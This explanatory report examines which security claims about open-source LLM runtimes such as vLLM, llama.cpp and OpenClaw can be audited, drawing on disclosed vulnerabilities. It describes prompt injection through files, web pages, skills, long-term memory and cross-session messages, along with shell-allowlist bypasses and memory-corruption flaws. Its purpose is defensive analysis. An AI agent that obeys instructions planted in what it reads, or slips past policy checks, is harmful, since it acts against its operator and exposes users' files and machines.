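# Auditable Security Properties in Open-Source LLM Runtimes: What Could Be Verified, and by Whom

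## What is an LLM runtime, and what makes a security claim about it auditable?

A large language model (LLM) consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for the arithmetic that turns input text into output text. LLM runtimes are the programs that put models to use, and there are two kinds. An inference runtime, or inference engine, loads a model's weights and computes its outputs. Two widely used examples are vLLM, which mostly runs on servers, and llama.cpp, which also runs on laptops and phones. An agent runtime sends text to a model and carries out the tool calls that come back, which are structured requests, such as to read a file or run a command. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack, is an agent runtime. The two kinds often work together. For example, OpenClaw can send text to a model on a vLLM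 server.

All three programs are open source, so an outsider could in principle check claims about their security. A claim is auditable when an outsider can obtain, reproduce and judge the evidence for it. How far an outsider can do this depends on what the software does between receiving text and acting on it.

### One request through an inference runtime

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces two short prompts through vLLM's code as it stood in August 2025. Before any prompt arrives, the server loads the model by building the network's structure in memory, copying the weights onto the graphics processor (GPU) and making a trial run to measure how much GPU memory remains. Loading already raises a security question, because a model usually comes as a repository, a folder published online that may hold Python files as well as the weights. Some models need those files to load, and running them gives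 their author the same powers on the machine as the server has.

When the prompt arrives, the runtime splits it into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as integers. It then assigns the request an ID and queues it. A scheduler picks the requests for the next step and allocates memory for each one's KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. vLLM allocates this memory in blocks of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks.

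The GPU then runs its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic. For speed, vLLM joins the tokens of all the scheduled requests into one long sequence and processes them together. Position numbers and attention masks control which tokens may influence each other, keeping each request to its own tokens. At this stage, the separation between two customers' prompts depends on correct indexing. The pass produces a score for every possible next token. The runtime draws one, appends it to the request and repeats the process until it meets a stop condition such as a length limit. It then turns the tokens back into text, returns the answer and releases the memory blocks. Their contents stay usable for a while, so if a later prompt opens with the same text, vLLM finds the blocks by a hash (a short fingerprint of the tokens) and reuses them.

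Other engines are built in much the same way. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines five of them, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and describes their common parts: a model loader, a request parser, a manager for concurrent jobs, a tokeniser for input, a memory manager and a detokeniser for output.

### One tool call through an agent runtime

Suppose a user writes to OpenClaw over Telegram and asks for a summary of a file, notes.txt. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, map the route such a message takes. The Telegram adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway, the central process that connects OpenClaw's parts. The runtime then assembles the model's input from standing instructions, installed skills (text files that explain how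 to do a task), the earlier conversation and the new message. The model's output contains a call to the tool `read` with the argument `notes.txt`. A parser extracts the tool's name and arguments, and a handler intercepts the call before it runs.

The runtime then checks policy, in the order described in OpenClaw's *Policy as code*. The session's permission mode determines which tools exist; a read-only session, for example, has no tool for editing files. The runtime next applies the tool policy, a set of lists of allowed and denied tools, where a denial always overrides an allowance. For a shell command, the runtime also decides whether to run it on the host machine, on another paired machine, or in a sandbox (a closed-off environment such as a Docker container). Some configurations also require a person's approval. OpenClaw ties that approval to the exact command, the working directory,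 the environment and hashes of the files involved, and refuses to run the command if any of these has changed since.

Reading notes.txt needs no shell, so the runtime opens the file itself, appends the contents to the conversation and calls the model again. Nous Research documents the same loop for its agent runtime, Hermes, which executes the tool calls, appends the results and repeats until the model returns plain text.

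The policy lists match tools by name. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that denying `write` while allowing `exec`, the tool for shell commands, does not make the shell read-only. The loop also makes the contents of notes.txt part of the model's input. If one line reads "send this folder to the following address", nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the model will treat it as data rather than as an instruction.

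### Who the attackers are

Someone who supplies a malicious model file attacks when the runtime loads it. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists a vulnerability of this kind in vLLM, where Python code from a malicious model repository could run on the server.

According to vLLM's *Security* guide for operators, setting an API key protects only some of the server's endpoints. Any remote client that can reach the port can query the model through `/invocations` or halt the service through `/pause` without a key, unless the operator filters requests before they reach the server.

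The attacker may be another tenant, a legitimate customer of the same server who wants to learn about the others. Because vLLM reuses cached blocks, a prompt that opens like someone else's recent prompt gets its first token back sooner. The tenant can guess an opening and time the reply to learn whether the guess was right. With openings of only eight tokens, this timing signal has an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. vLLM can include a secret "salt" in the hash of the first block so that only requests with the same salt share a cache, but this protects only requests that carry a salt.

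A web page, email or pasted log that an agent reads can carry instructions that the model then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers point out that this can happen even when only the owner can message the assistant.

Finally, one OpenClaw advisory in OSV (2026) states explicitly that the model itself is not a trusted party under the project's security model. There is little alternative, because the runtime receives the same tool call whether a stranger's text has misled the model or training has left it with a bad tendency. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the policy engine has no access to the intent behind the call. A property that should survive a misled model therefore has to hold for any output the model could produce.

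Maintainers also exclude some attackers from their security claims. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator, and its maintainers do not claim that it separates hostile users who share one gateway. They normally close prompt injection reports without action unless the reporter also shows a way past authentication, policy or the sandbox. These choices are defensible, but they mean that "secure" has a narrower meaning in a project's own documents than a casual reader would suppose.

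### The six parts of an auditable claim

An auditable security claim needs six things: a property, the exact version of the code and its configuration, the attacker, the assumptions and trusted base, the evidence, and instructions for rerunning the check. The property is a precise statement of what the software must never or always do. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has checked as part of it.

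An operator might reasonably want two security claims, for example. The model-code claim is that the server runs no code shipped with a model unless the operator allows it. The workspace claim is that the agent reads no file outside its workspace, the folder set aside for its work. Both claims fit in a plain sentence but take some work to complete.

| Part | Model-code claim, for vLLM | Workspace claim, for OpenClaw |
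|---|---|---|
| Property | No code from a model's repository executes unless the operator has set `--trust-remote-code` | Whatever the model outputs, every file that a tool call opens for reading lies inside the workspace once all links in its path are resolved |
| Version and configuration | One commit, with the versions of its dependencies; the flag off | One release; file tools restricted to the workspace; shell tools denied, or confined to a sandbox with a stated list of visible folders |
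| Attacker | The author of the model repository | The author of any text the agent reads; the model |
| Assumptions and trusted base | Python, PyTorch, the model-loading libraries, plugins; private cache folders | The operating system, plugins, the container software; no hostile person edits the configuration |
| Evidence | For example, a test that loads a booby-trapped repository for every supported model type | For example, a proof that every tool opens files through one correct path check |
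| Rerunning the check | Commit hash, container image, test repositories, commands, expected results | The same, plus the configuration file |

Whether a security claim is true can depend on configuration. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the workspace as the default directory and "not a hard sandbox". Relative paths such as `notes.txt` resolve inside it, but absolute paths can reach elsewhere on the machine unless sandboxing is on. A claim that the workspace confines the agent is therefore false under default settings, by design. The optional setting `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` confines the file tools, but a shell command can still print any file the process has permission to read, and by default OpenClaw allows shell commands on the host without asking. The file tools in Docker's agent software are also unrestricted until the operator supplies a list of folders.

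The claim that a model's code runs only if the operator allows it can be true and still offer no protection, depending on the configuration. NVIDIA's instructions for serving one of its models on vLLM 0.28.0 include `--trust-remote-code` in the command to copy. An operator who pastes that command has allowed the model's code to run, perhaps without knowing it.

Versions matter because the same claim can be true of one release and false of another. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 two files in vLLM loaded parts of certain models with the permission hardcoded to "true", whatever the operator had chosen. OpenClaw had a similar gap. Its code for loading images mentioned in a prompt skipped the workspace check that the file tools applied (OSV, 2026). In both cases a check existed, but some code bypassed it. Both lacked what security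 engineers call complete mediation, which requires every action with an outside effect to pass through the check. Evidence that a check is correct is of limited use without evidence that nothing bypasses it.

Even the word "workspace" needs a definition. On the host, OpenClaw's confined file tools also accept linked Git worktrees, which are additional working copies of the workspace's repository and can be elsewhere on the disk. Unless the specification (the written property against which someone checks the code) counts those folders as part of the workspace, the claim fails even though the feature works as intended.

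It is easy to leave components out of the trusted base. vLLM loads files from its cache folders without verifying their integrity, and some of the formats can execute code, so a person who can write to those folders can run code without a malicious model. When OpenClaw's sandbox is a remote machine reached over SSH, OpenClaw's access setting does not make the shell there read-only, so the remote host's policy must.

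### Kinds of evidence

One way to gather evidence for a security claim is to read the source code and look for a path that breaks the claimed property. The result depends on the reader's skill, and nobody else can repeat the review exactly.

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It covers only those inputs, and the expected results may be wrong. Suwansathit and colleagues found an OpenClaw test which confirmed that the Telegram adapter admitted people by username. Admitting people this way was a flaw because a username can pass from one person to another. The developers' fix reversed the test's expected result.

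Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes or wrong behaviour. Crashes are easy to detect, but a fuzzer needs a rule to recognise wrong behaviour. Over 35% of the 929 inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues examined showed symptoms other than a crash.

Model checking exhaustively searches the states of a simplified, bounded description of a system (the "model", which here does not mean a language model). The result holds for that description, and the real code may differ from it.

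A deductive proof is a machine-checked argument that a property holds for every input its assumptions allow. For the workspace claim, it would cover every file path a model could write, whereas a test covers only a list of them. People still have to judge whether the specification matches what they want.

Remote attestation is a signed hardware report of which software a machine has loaded. It ties a running service to particular code but does not show whether that code is any good.

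### What open source contributes

Some checks do not require the source code. For example, anyone with permission can fuzz a closed server over the network. Outsiders do need the source to review the code, prove properties of it, or confirm that a build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source gets the same binary, byte for byte. Without a reproducible build, outsiders cannot connect the program identified by an attested fingerprint to any source they have read.

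Access to the source is not enough to complete any of these checks. A reader also needs a specification to compare the code against, a tester needs the configuration and often the hardware, and neither can tell from a public repository what a given company is running. Open code also did not prevent flaws in vLLM or OpenClaw, though it presumably helped researchers find those in OpenClaw. vLLM's hardcoded permissions were in public files and, according to OSV, remained after two earlier fixes for related flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

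The evidence can also become unavailable while the program stays public. OpenClaw's maintainers have used model checking on several of its riskiest paths, and OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists the claims, the assumptions and the commands to run. Outsiders cannot run those commands because the repository that held the models is not publicly reachable. By the standard of the six parts, the claims are specified but not currently auditable.

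### The runtime and the model's behaviour

Both example claims could conceivably be proved, because they concern what the runtime does with a model's files or output and don't depend on whether the model's answers are sensible or true. The truthfulness of an answer depends on the weights, the prompt and the facts of the world, and nobody has a specification of "true answer" to check a program against. At best, a proof about an inference runtime would show that it correctly computes the model's output from its weights, and that output could still be false.

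The same division applies to agents. A path check in the file tool is code, whereas a prompt instruction not to open private files is a request to the model. OpenClaw's maintainers class such instructions as soft guidance. Even a perfect path check doesn't control the model's judgement, so an agent that never reads outside its workspace can still email a confidential file from inside it to the wrong person.

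Gordic describes a feature called guided decoding, in which the operator supplies a grammar that restricts the model's output. At each step, the runtime sets the score of every token the grammar forbids to minus infinity, so the model cannot output it. In Gordic's example, the grammar allows only the words "Positive" and "Negative", and one of the prompts is "This sucks". A proof about the runtime could establish that the answer, if it runs to completion, will be one of those two words, but not that it will be "Negative", which depends on the model.

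## How do today's runtimes fail, and which properties would rule those failures out?

Disclosed vulnerabilities are a good guide to which properties are worth checking, because each record describes something the software did but should not have done. Researchers have sorted several hundred such records for LLM runtimes. In inference runtimes, most flaws are errors programmers have made for decades, such as trusting a length written in a file without checking it. Agent runtimes have these errors too, but they can also fail when every part works as its developer intended.

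### Malicious model files

In *LIMA*, Sen, Longoria and Liu collected 60 vulnerabilities that NVD lists for four open-source programs: 25 in vLLM, 15 in llama.cpp, 15 in Ollama and 5 in LocalAI. Ollama and LocalAI download and manage models and pass the computation to an engine such as llama.cpp. All three researchers independently labelled the cause of each flaw using the code and the patch, then settled disagreements by discussion. They reproduced 58 of the 60 in containers and released the set-ups. One of the two exceptions was the timing leak in vLLM's shared cache, which needs several tenants on one server.

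The largest class consists of 25 flaws (42%) that a malicious model file can trigger before anyone sends a prompt. Another 17 come from unchecked requests to the server, and 7 come from unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding program objects from bytes an attacker may have written. The other 11 involve exposed network services, caches and web pages.

Many local models come as GGUF files. The header of a GGUF file records the number of metadata entries, the length of each string and the dimensions of each block of weights. The loader uses these numbers to calculate how much memory to allocate. If a multiplication exceeds the largest value an integer can hold, the result wraps around to a small one. The loader then allocates too little memory, and the data it reads from the file overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls that data can sometimes make the program run their own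 code.

Rewriting the loader in a memory-safe language removes only part of the problem. Ollama's loader is in Go, which stops a program that tries to write outside a buffer. Sen and colleagues found that Ollama 0.17.0 converted very large string lengths into negative numbers, which passed the length check because they were below any limit. Go halted the server when the code tried to use a negative length, so a 48-byte file could still crash it. A useful property therefore has to require, as well as memory safety, that the loader return a model or an error for every possible file, within a stated memory limit.

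Fixes in one program also fail to reach others that read the same format. The developers of llama.cpp had already fixed an overflow in the field that counts metadata entries. LocalAI uses a different parser, which didn't limit the same field and tried to allocate memory for over four billion entries. Even within llama.cpp, one fix missed neighbouring code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an overflow in the GGUF parser that bypassed the fix for a similar flaw in the same file. (A CVE number publicly identifies a disclosed vulnerability.) Two months later, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) described a header value that the parser required to be a power of two but did not limit in size.

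Sen and colleagues note that the fixes for memory corruption were consistently small, often a single comparison. But repairing some fields gives little evidence that the fields nobody has examined are safe. The claim worth checking is that no sequence of bytes can make any part of the parser corrupt memory.

Twelve of the 60 flaws let an attacker's input run as code. Seven arose because vLLM's processes exchanged data using pickle, a Python format that can specify code to run when a program loads the data. Two more came from loading weights through pickle. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for this, has a restricted loading mode, but versions before 2.6.0 had a flaw that let code run even in that mode. One flaw was in llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, where the code arrived in a chat template, the part of a model's metadata that lays out a conversation as text. The remaining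 two were in LocalAI, where settings supplied by a user became part of a command. Sen and colleagues then found a new flaw in LocalAI, which would start a program named in an imported model configuration without checking which program it was.

These cases widen the previous section's model-code claim, because a specification that covers only the Python files in a model's repository would miss pickled weights, templates and configuration. Replacing pickle with a data-only format would remove the risk from pickle, and safetensors already does this for weights.

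The dataset contains only public flaws, and vLLM's high count partly reflects features that the other programs lack, such as a cache shared between tenants. Sen and colleagues also built a scanner that found seven new vulnerabilities and 13 known ones in what they describe as the latest stable releases. Nine of the 13 were in vLLM 0.8.3. Their references run to at least the end of February 2026, by which time vLLM had reached version 0.14.1, so those nine results are weak evidence about whether its developers had left known flaws open.

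### Memory that one thread frees while another uses it

A perfect model-file parser would not have prevented most of the ten llama.cpp flaws reported in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026). Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, looked at places where other code passes objects to the C++ core, which allocates and frees memory manually. They examined the Android binding (the code that connects an app to the library), the HTTP server and the handling of model metadata.

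Two of the most severe flaws involve the memory-saving option `--sleep-idle-seconds`, which makes the server free the model after a period without requests. A request handler confirms that the server is awake and releases its lock before reading the request. If the main thread frees the model in between, the handler then uses the freed memory, an error known as use after free. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) lists six endpoints that are open to this because they skip the server's task queue. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, which covers the other flaw, notes that an attacker would have to hit a narrow window while the server is going to sleep. Tokarev and Itach made the server read from an address they controlled, but they did not build a complete attack on it. In an Android app, the same kind of error let them run code. The Android binding had a lock, but the code that freed the model's working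 state and the code that used that state did not both take the lock.

Most of the other flaws are mistakes about size. NVD's *CVE-2026-43627* describes unchecked multiplications in the function that allocates space for a batch of input. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70638* (2026) describes another in the Android binding, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-43628* (2026) records an integer underflow in a sampler, the component that picks the next token. NVD's *CVE-2026-43622* reports that the Android binding also allocated memory with one language's function and released it with another's. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70639* (2026) describes a crash that occurs when a corrupt model file fails to load.

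The last two flaws are in code that restores saved state from disk. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) describes a routine that restores a KV cache without checking the size of a write for overflow. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes a separate routine, for what llama.cpp calls recurrent memory, that reads past the end of an array and puts memory addresses into the server's log. To exploit either flaw, an attacker must be able to write to the folder where the server keeps saved state. Both flaws therefore violate a security claim unless it rules out such an attacker by listing that folder in its trusted base.

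Five of the ten flaws, including both in the server, were still present in the build that Tokarev and Itach checked on 1 June 2026. They have published their own patches for these.

The sleeping server lacks the property that no thread uses an object after another thread has freed it, regardless of the order in which their steps run. Ordinary tests rarely hit the order that triggers the bug. Tokarev and Itach found it by writing two threads' steps side by side on a timeline, looking for a harmful overlap, and checking whether the code allowed it. Model checking can automate this kind of search.

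llama.cpp can also spread its arithmetic over several machines. Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* describes how the component that receives this work skipped all its bounds checks when one field of a message was zero. Anyone who could connect to its port could read and write the program's memory, until build b8492 fixed the flaw.

### An error message and a video decoder

CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM combined two flaws in third-party libraries. When the image library PIL can't read an image, its error message includes the memory address of the object that holds the data, and vLLM returned this message to the client. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that attackers have to guess them. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that the leak reduces the number of guesses from four billion to about eight.

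The other flaw was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000 images. FFmpeg is media software bundled with OpenCV, the library vLLM uses to read video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) explains that an image file can make the decoder reassign its colour channels. The decoder then wrote full-resolution brightness data into a buffer meant for colour data, which was a quarter of the size.

Together, the two flaws let an unauthenticated attacker run commands on the server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), they affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, but only on servers running a video model. vLLM requires no authentication by default. Setting an API key did not help, because the attack could use `/invocations`, one of the endpoints the key does not protect.

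Even a correct proof that vLLM's own Python code had no memory errors would not have ruled out this attack. The decoder was part of the trusted base, three layers down, where few people writing a security claim for vLLM would think to look. To rule out the failure, a claim must cover either the decoder's memory safety or its confinement to a separate process with no access to anything valuable. The claim must also establish that no response to a client contains a memory address.

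vLLM's developers tried to establish that smaller property and missed some of the code. On 9 January 2026 they added a function that strips addresses from error messages and called it at four places. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) recounts what followed. Six days later, a new set of endpoints, compatible with Anthropic's interface, returned error messages without calling the function. Developers repeated the omission in March and again in May, and by 26 May five places in the code leaked. The server did have a general error handler that cleaned messages, but these endpoints caught their errors before the handler could see them, or used a type of connection that never reaches it. The advisory recommends cleaning every outgoing error in one layer instead. It also warns that the function recognises addresses by a narrow text pattern, which a differently formatted address would not match.

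vLLM's limit on video frames had a similar gap. One way of loading video decodes at most 32 frames by default, but vLLM applied no limit to frames sent as a list of encoded images, according to a notice carried by NixOS, a Linux distribution. A single request could exhaust the server's memory until version 0.19.0 fixed this.

### Familiar weaknesses across LLM packages

The errors in these engines are typical of LLM software. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's advisory database for LLM-related terms and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. These affect 133 packages, from inference engines to agent frameworks. Each advisory has labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of programming errors.

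Code injection is the most frequent label, with 24 uses, followed by unsafe deserialisation and command injection, with 22 each. Operating-system command injection, a narrower label, has 19, as does cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. Path traversal, in which a crafted file path reaches outside its intended folder, has 18. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of programming weakness specific to LLMs.

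That conclusion is sound about code, but it is weaker than it looks because the method was unlikely to produce any other. People who file advisories choose labels from an existing catalogue, so a new kind of failure tends to get the nearest old label. Also, 35 of the advisories have little to do with LLMs, because they concern packages whose main purpose is something else.

Shifat and colleagues partly addressed this by reading 100 advisories and relabelling them with a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Supply-chain risk applied to 44, excessive agency (giving a model more power than its task needs) to 20 and prompt injection to 18. Seven combined prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive agency. The CWE label for such a case might be "command injection", which correctly names the coding error but omits that the command came from a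 model.

Security engineers already know how to state "no command injection" or "no path traversal" as a property, and they have tools to look for violations. The hard part is finding every route by which a model's output reaches a command.

### 470 advisories against one agent runtime

The largest body of evidence on those routes comes from OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University counted 470 advisories and sorted them by faulty component and type of attack. The types follow a standard list of attack stages, plus one the researchers added for manipulating the text a model reads. For representative cases, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause. Their detailed breakdowns use a February snapshot of 190 advisories, and the totals by component use all 470.

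| Component | What it does | February snapshot | All 470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects and authenticates the other parts | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from Telegram, Slack and other platforms | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out file, browser and other tool calls | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | Keeps sandboxed tools away from the host | 17 | 39 |
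| Plugins and skills | Add third-party code and instructions | 7 | 28 |
| Model's context | Holds the text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Other | Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 |

The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

Advisory counts depend on how hard people looked as well as on how many flaws exist. OpenClaw gained over 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, and the first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February. The command policy had the most advisories in the February snapshot but ranked third by April, even though its count rose from 46 to 77, because researchers were finding even more flaws elsewhere. The host system, the model provider and messages between agents went from no advisories to six in the same period, and presumably most of those flaws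 already existed in February. Counts also depend on how often developers copied a mistake. In the February snapshot, 13 advisories describe essentially one error in different messaging channels.

OpenClaw's 470 advisories therefore do not show that it is less secure than a runtime with ten. The causes of the advisories are more informative than their number, although Suwansathit and colleagues do not report how often independent readers would classify an advisory the same way.

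### Why an allowlist that reads command text fails

An operator can give OpenClaw an allowlist of shell commands. Before running a command, OpenClaw splits it into parts, identifies the programs and options, and compares them with the list. This works only if OpenClaw interprets the command exactly as the shell and the programs will. Between 22 and 24 February, its developers fixed three flaws in which OpenClaw interpreted commands differently.

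In one, OpenClaw and the shell parsed a backslash at the end of a line differently. The shell discards the backslash and joins the two lines, while OpenClaw treated the backslash and newline as an ordinary character. OpenClaw could therefore approve text containing a command that only the shell recognized.

Another failure involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many standard tools, including a shell. When a person chose to always allow a command that used BusyBox, OpenClaw saved the approval for BusyBox as a whole instead of the specific tool. An approval for one task could then cover any command that BusyBox's shell could run.

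The third concerned forbidden options. OpenClaw listed only their full names, but many GNU tools also accept a shortened name as long as it is unambiguous, so the shortened name of a forbidden option passed the check.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the text of a command reveals what the command will do. A longer list of forbidden patterns would not fix this, because each program can interpret its arguments in its own way. They recommend either using an interpreter that reproduces the shell's behaviour or running approved programs directly, with a fixed list of arguments and no shell. Running programs directly is simpler and would remove the mismatch over line endings. But it would not by itself have stopped the other two, because BusyBox can choose among its tools without a shell, and GNU programs can expand option names without one.

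A property that limits a command's effects is more dependable. When a sandbox blocks access to a folder, the operating system enforces the block whichever program attempts the access, so the protection doesn't depend on predicting what a command means. An allowlist is a poor security boundary, but it can still reduce the number of commands a person has to approve.

The tool-dispatch code had the same weakness with addresses and paths. Seven advisories in the February snapshot describe ways to bypass a filter meant to stop the agent from fetching internal network addresses. The filter recognised some ways of writing a forbidden address but missed others that lead to the same machine. Eight describe paths that escaped their folder after the code checked them without first resolving their links. Another seven describe size limits that the runtime checked only after allocating the memory.

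### Trust decided separately at each call site

The most far-reaching problem is that OpenClaw decides whom to trust separately in each part of the code that needs to know. Fifteen messaging channels each had their own code for recognising permitted senders and verifying that a message came from the platform. Several had the same flaw as the Telegram adapter, which had accepted usernames. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, OpenClaw accepted display names as proof of identity, although any user can change theirs. The fix removed the name from the function, so the compiler now rejects code that still tries to match by name. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws of this kind, which is true provided that every channel used it.

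The gateway shows how separate decisions can combine badly. A tool call could specify which gateway to contact, and OpenClaw's client would send its access token to that address without confirming that it belonged to the operator. Anyone with a valid token could also change the list of approved commands through the same route that ran ordinary commands. Each decision was reasonable if the other parts worked as intended, but together they allowed a model's output to trigger arbitrary commands on the host, and no single check covered the whole path. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated a related incident in which a link to a malicious web page was enough to change OpenClaw's settings, including the one that requires a person's confirmation. In all these cases, the model or a stranger could rewrite the policy, so it offered little protection however well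 OpenClaw enforced it.

The container boundary also relied on trust. OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings straight to Docker, including the list of host folders that the sandbox could access. Anyone who could influence those settings could expose the host's files or the interface that controls Docker. The fix blocks a list of sensitive folders but leaves every other folder available, so a confinement claim should state which folders the sandbox may access.

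An agent can hold separate conversations, called sessions, and one session can send a message to another. OpenClaw stored such messages as though the user had typed them, so an attacker who misled the agent in one session could give instructions in another with the user's authority. OpenClaw now records whether each message came from a user, another session or the system, and adds a short note that the model can read. A checker can examine this record, but whether the note leads the model to give the message less weight depends on the model's behaviour.

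MITRE found that OpenClaw stored material from web pages, users and skills in its long-term memory without recording the source. An instruction planted in one conversation can then affect a later one, after the page it came from is gone. To separate sessions fully, a runtime has to track sources in memory as well as in messages.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose that every request should carry a record of its origin and pass through one policy boundary that can see the whole route. They have not built such a boundary for OpenClaw. An error in the boundary would affect everything, but a checker would have one component to examine instead of today's dozens of scattered decisions. The checker would still need to show separately that nothing bypasses the boundary, as vLLM's error messages illustrate.

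### Skills that act through text

Some attacks never trigger a policy check. A user published a skill called yahoofinance on OpenClaw's public registry. Its instructions listed an extra program as a requirement and included where to download it. OpenClaw gave these instructions the same standing in the model's input as the operator's own. The model passed them on, and anyone who followed them installed malware outside OpenClaw. The runtime itself only opened a permitted file and displayed text to its user, as it is supposed to.

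MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt and exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make it look trustworthy. The skill had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, and it ran code on the user's system. A sandbox or an approval step can still limit the damage when a skill acts through tool calls, but not when it acts by persuading a person, because the runtime then has no tool call to block.

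Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that the registry should review and sign skills, and that the runtime should mark third-party text for the model. A signature would establish that a skill is the one its publisher uploaded. That property is precise and checkable, but a malicious publisher can still sign a malicious skill.

### From failures to properties

Each property below still needs the other five parts of an auditable claim. "None" marks a failure that no property of the runtime's code would rule out.

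| Failure | Property that would rule it out | What a checker would examine |
|---|---|---|
| A model file, image or saved state corrupts memory or crashes the server | **Memory safety of parsers:** for every input, the parser stays within memory it has allocated, respects a size limit and returns a result or an error | Size calculations, integer conversions and limits, including those in bundled decoders |
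| One thread frees an object that another is using | **Safe lifetimes:** no thread uses an object after any thread has freed it, in any order of steps | Every path that uses or frees a shared object, and the locks it holds |
| Loading a model runs its author's code | **No code execution from model files:** weights, templates and configuration cannot start code unless the operator allows it | Every deserialiser, template engine and program launch that loading can reach |
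| The runtime contacts an internal machine or sends a token to a stranger | **Restricted network fetches:** it connects only to permitted addresses and sends each credential only to its configured recipient | The address it finally connects to, after name lookup and redirects, in every function that opens a connection |
| One customer learns about another's prompts | **Separation of tenants' data:** one tenant's prompts do not affect what another receives | Cache keys, memory indexing and error messages; response times need their own property and measurements |
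| A stranger poses as a permitted sender | **Sender authentication:** the runtime acts only on verified messages from permanent account IDs on the operator's list | The identity and signature checks in every messaging channel |
| A tool call avoids the policy, or the policy misreads it | **Complete mediation of tool calls:** every action passes a check that sees the operation the system will carry out, and the model cannot change the policy | All code that can reach files, commands or the network, and everything that can write to the policy |
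| A tool opens a file outside its folder | **Workspace confinement:** every file opened lies inside the workspace after the system has resolved all links | The file actually opened, the folders visible in the sandbox and any access through the shell |
| One conversation gives orders in another | **Session separation:** text crosses between sessions only with permission and keeps a true record of its source | Every write to conversation history and long-term memory |
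| An old approval covers a new command | **Single-use approvals:** one approval permits at most one run of exactly the command that the person saw | How the runtime stores, matches and cancels approvals, including when two requests arrive together |
| A malicious skill persuades the user to install something | None | A registry can review the skill, and a signature can identify its publisher |
| Injected text leads the model to make a harmful call that the policy permits | None | A stricter policy can limit what such a call could do |
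| A person approves a harmful command after a misleading explanation | None | A checker can confirm that the person saw the exact command, but not that they understood it |

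## How much can testing and fuzzing show?

Fuzzing a file parser is simple to set up. The fuzzer alters some bytes in a file, runs the parser on it and watches for a crash. Every run starts from the same state, so a file that crashes the parser once will normally crash it again.

An inference server is harder to fuzz because batching and a shared cache can make the outcome of one request depend on what else the server received and when. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw of this kind. An earlier fix relied on a safety check that used a setting shared by the whole process. If the server handled several parts of a prompt at once, those parts could get past the check. A test that sent them one at a time would have missed the problem.

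A second difficulty is recognising failures that don't crash the server. The rule for identifying a failure, called a test oracle, is hard to write for a language model because even a correct server can answer the same prompt in different ways.

### What users had reported by 2024

Liu and colleagues drew their 929 inference-engine bugs from reports that developers had closed by 1 December 2024. Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms, wrong output 13%, features that did not work 11%, abnormal speed or memory use 6%, hangs 4% and silent internal errors 1%. Among the 664 bugs that appeared while an engine was running a model, 18% produced wrong output.

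The study sorted the causes of the bugs into 28 types. Faults in the engines' own functions, such as wrongly implemented algorithms, accounted for 41% of cases, incompatible hardware or software versions for 29%, and configuration for 23%. Concurrent requests caused only 39 bugs, and cache management only 11.

Those last two counts are probably too low, because people can report only what they notice. Of the 102 bugs that affected the text of an answer, 37 produced garbled characters, 20 produced nonsense, 15 produced answers of abnormal length and 13 repeated the same string. Users can easily spot any of these. The other 17 produced answers that varied between set-ups even with randomness switched off. Liu and colleagues propose these five signs as rules for automated testing, and their trial on llama.cpp found two bugs that its developers then fixed. But if a cache error turns one plausible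 answer into another, the only sign is the inconsistency between answers, which a user who asks once cannot see.

The engines' own tests also miss many bugs. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of vLLM and the widely used model library Transformers in which the existing tests had missed most bugs, often because the test cases were inadequate.

### GRIEF, a fuzzer for inference servers

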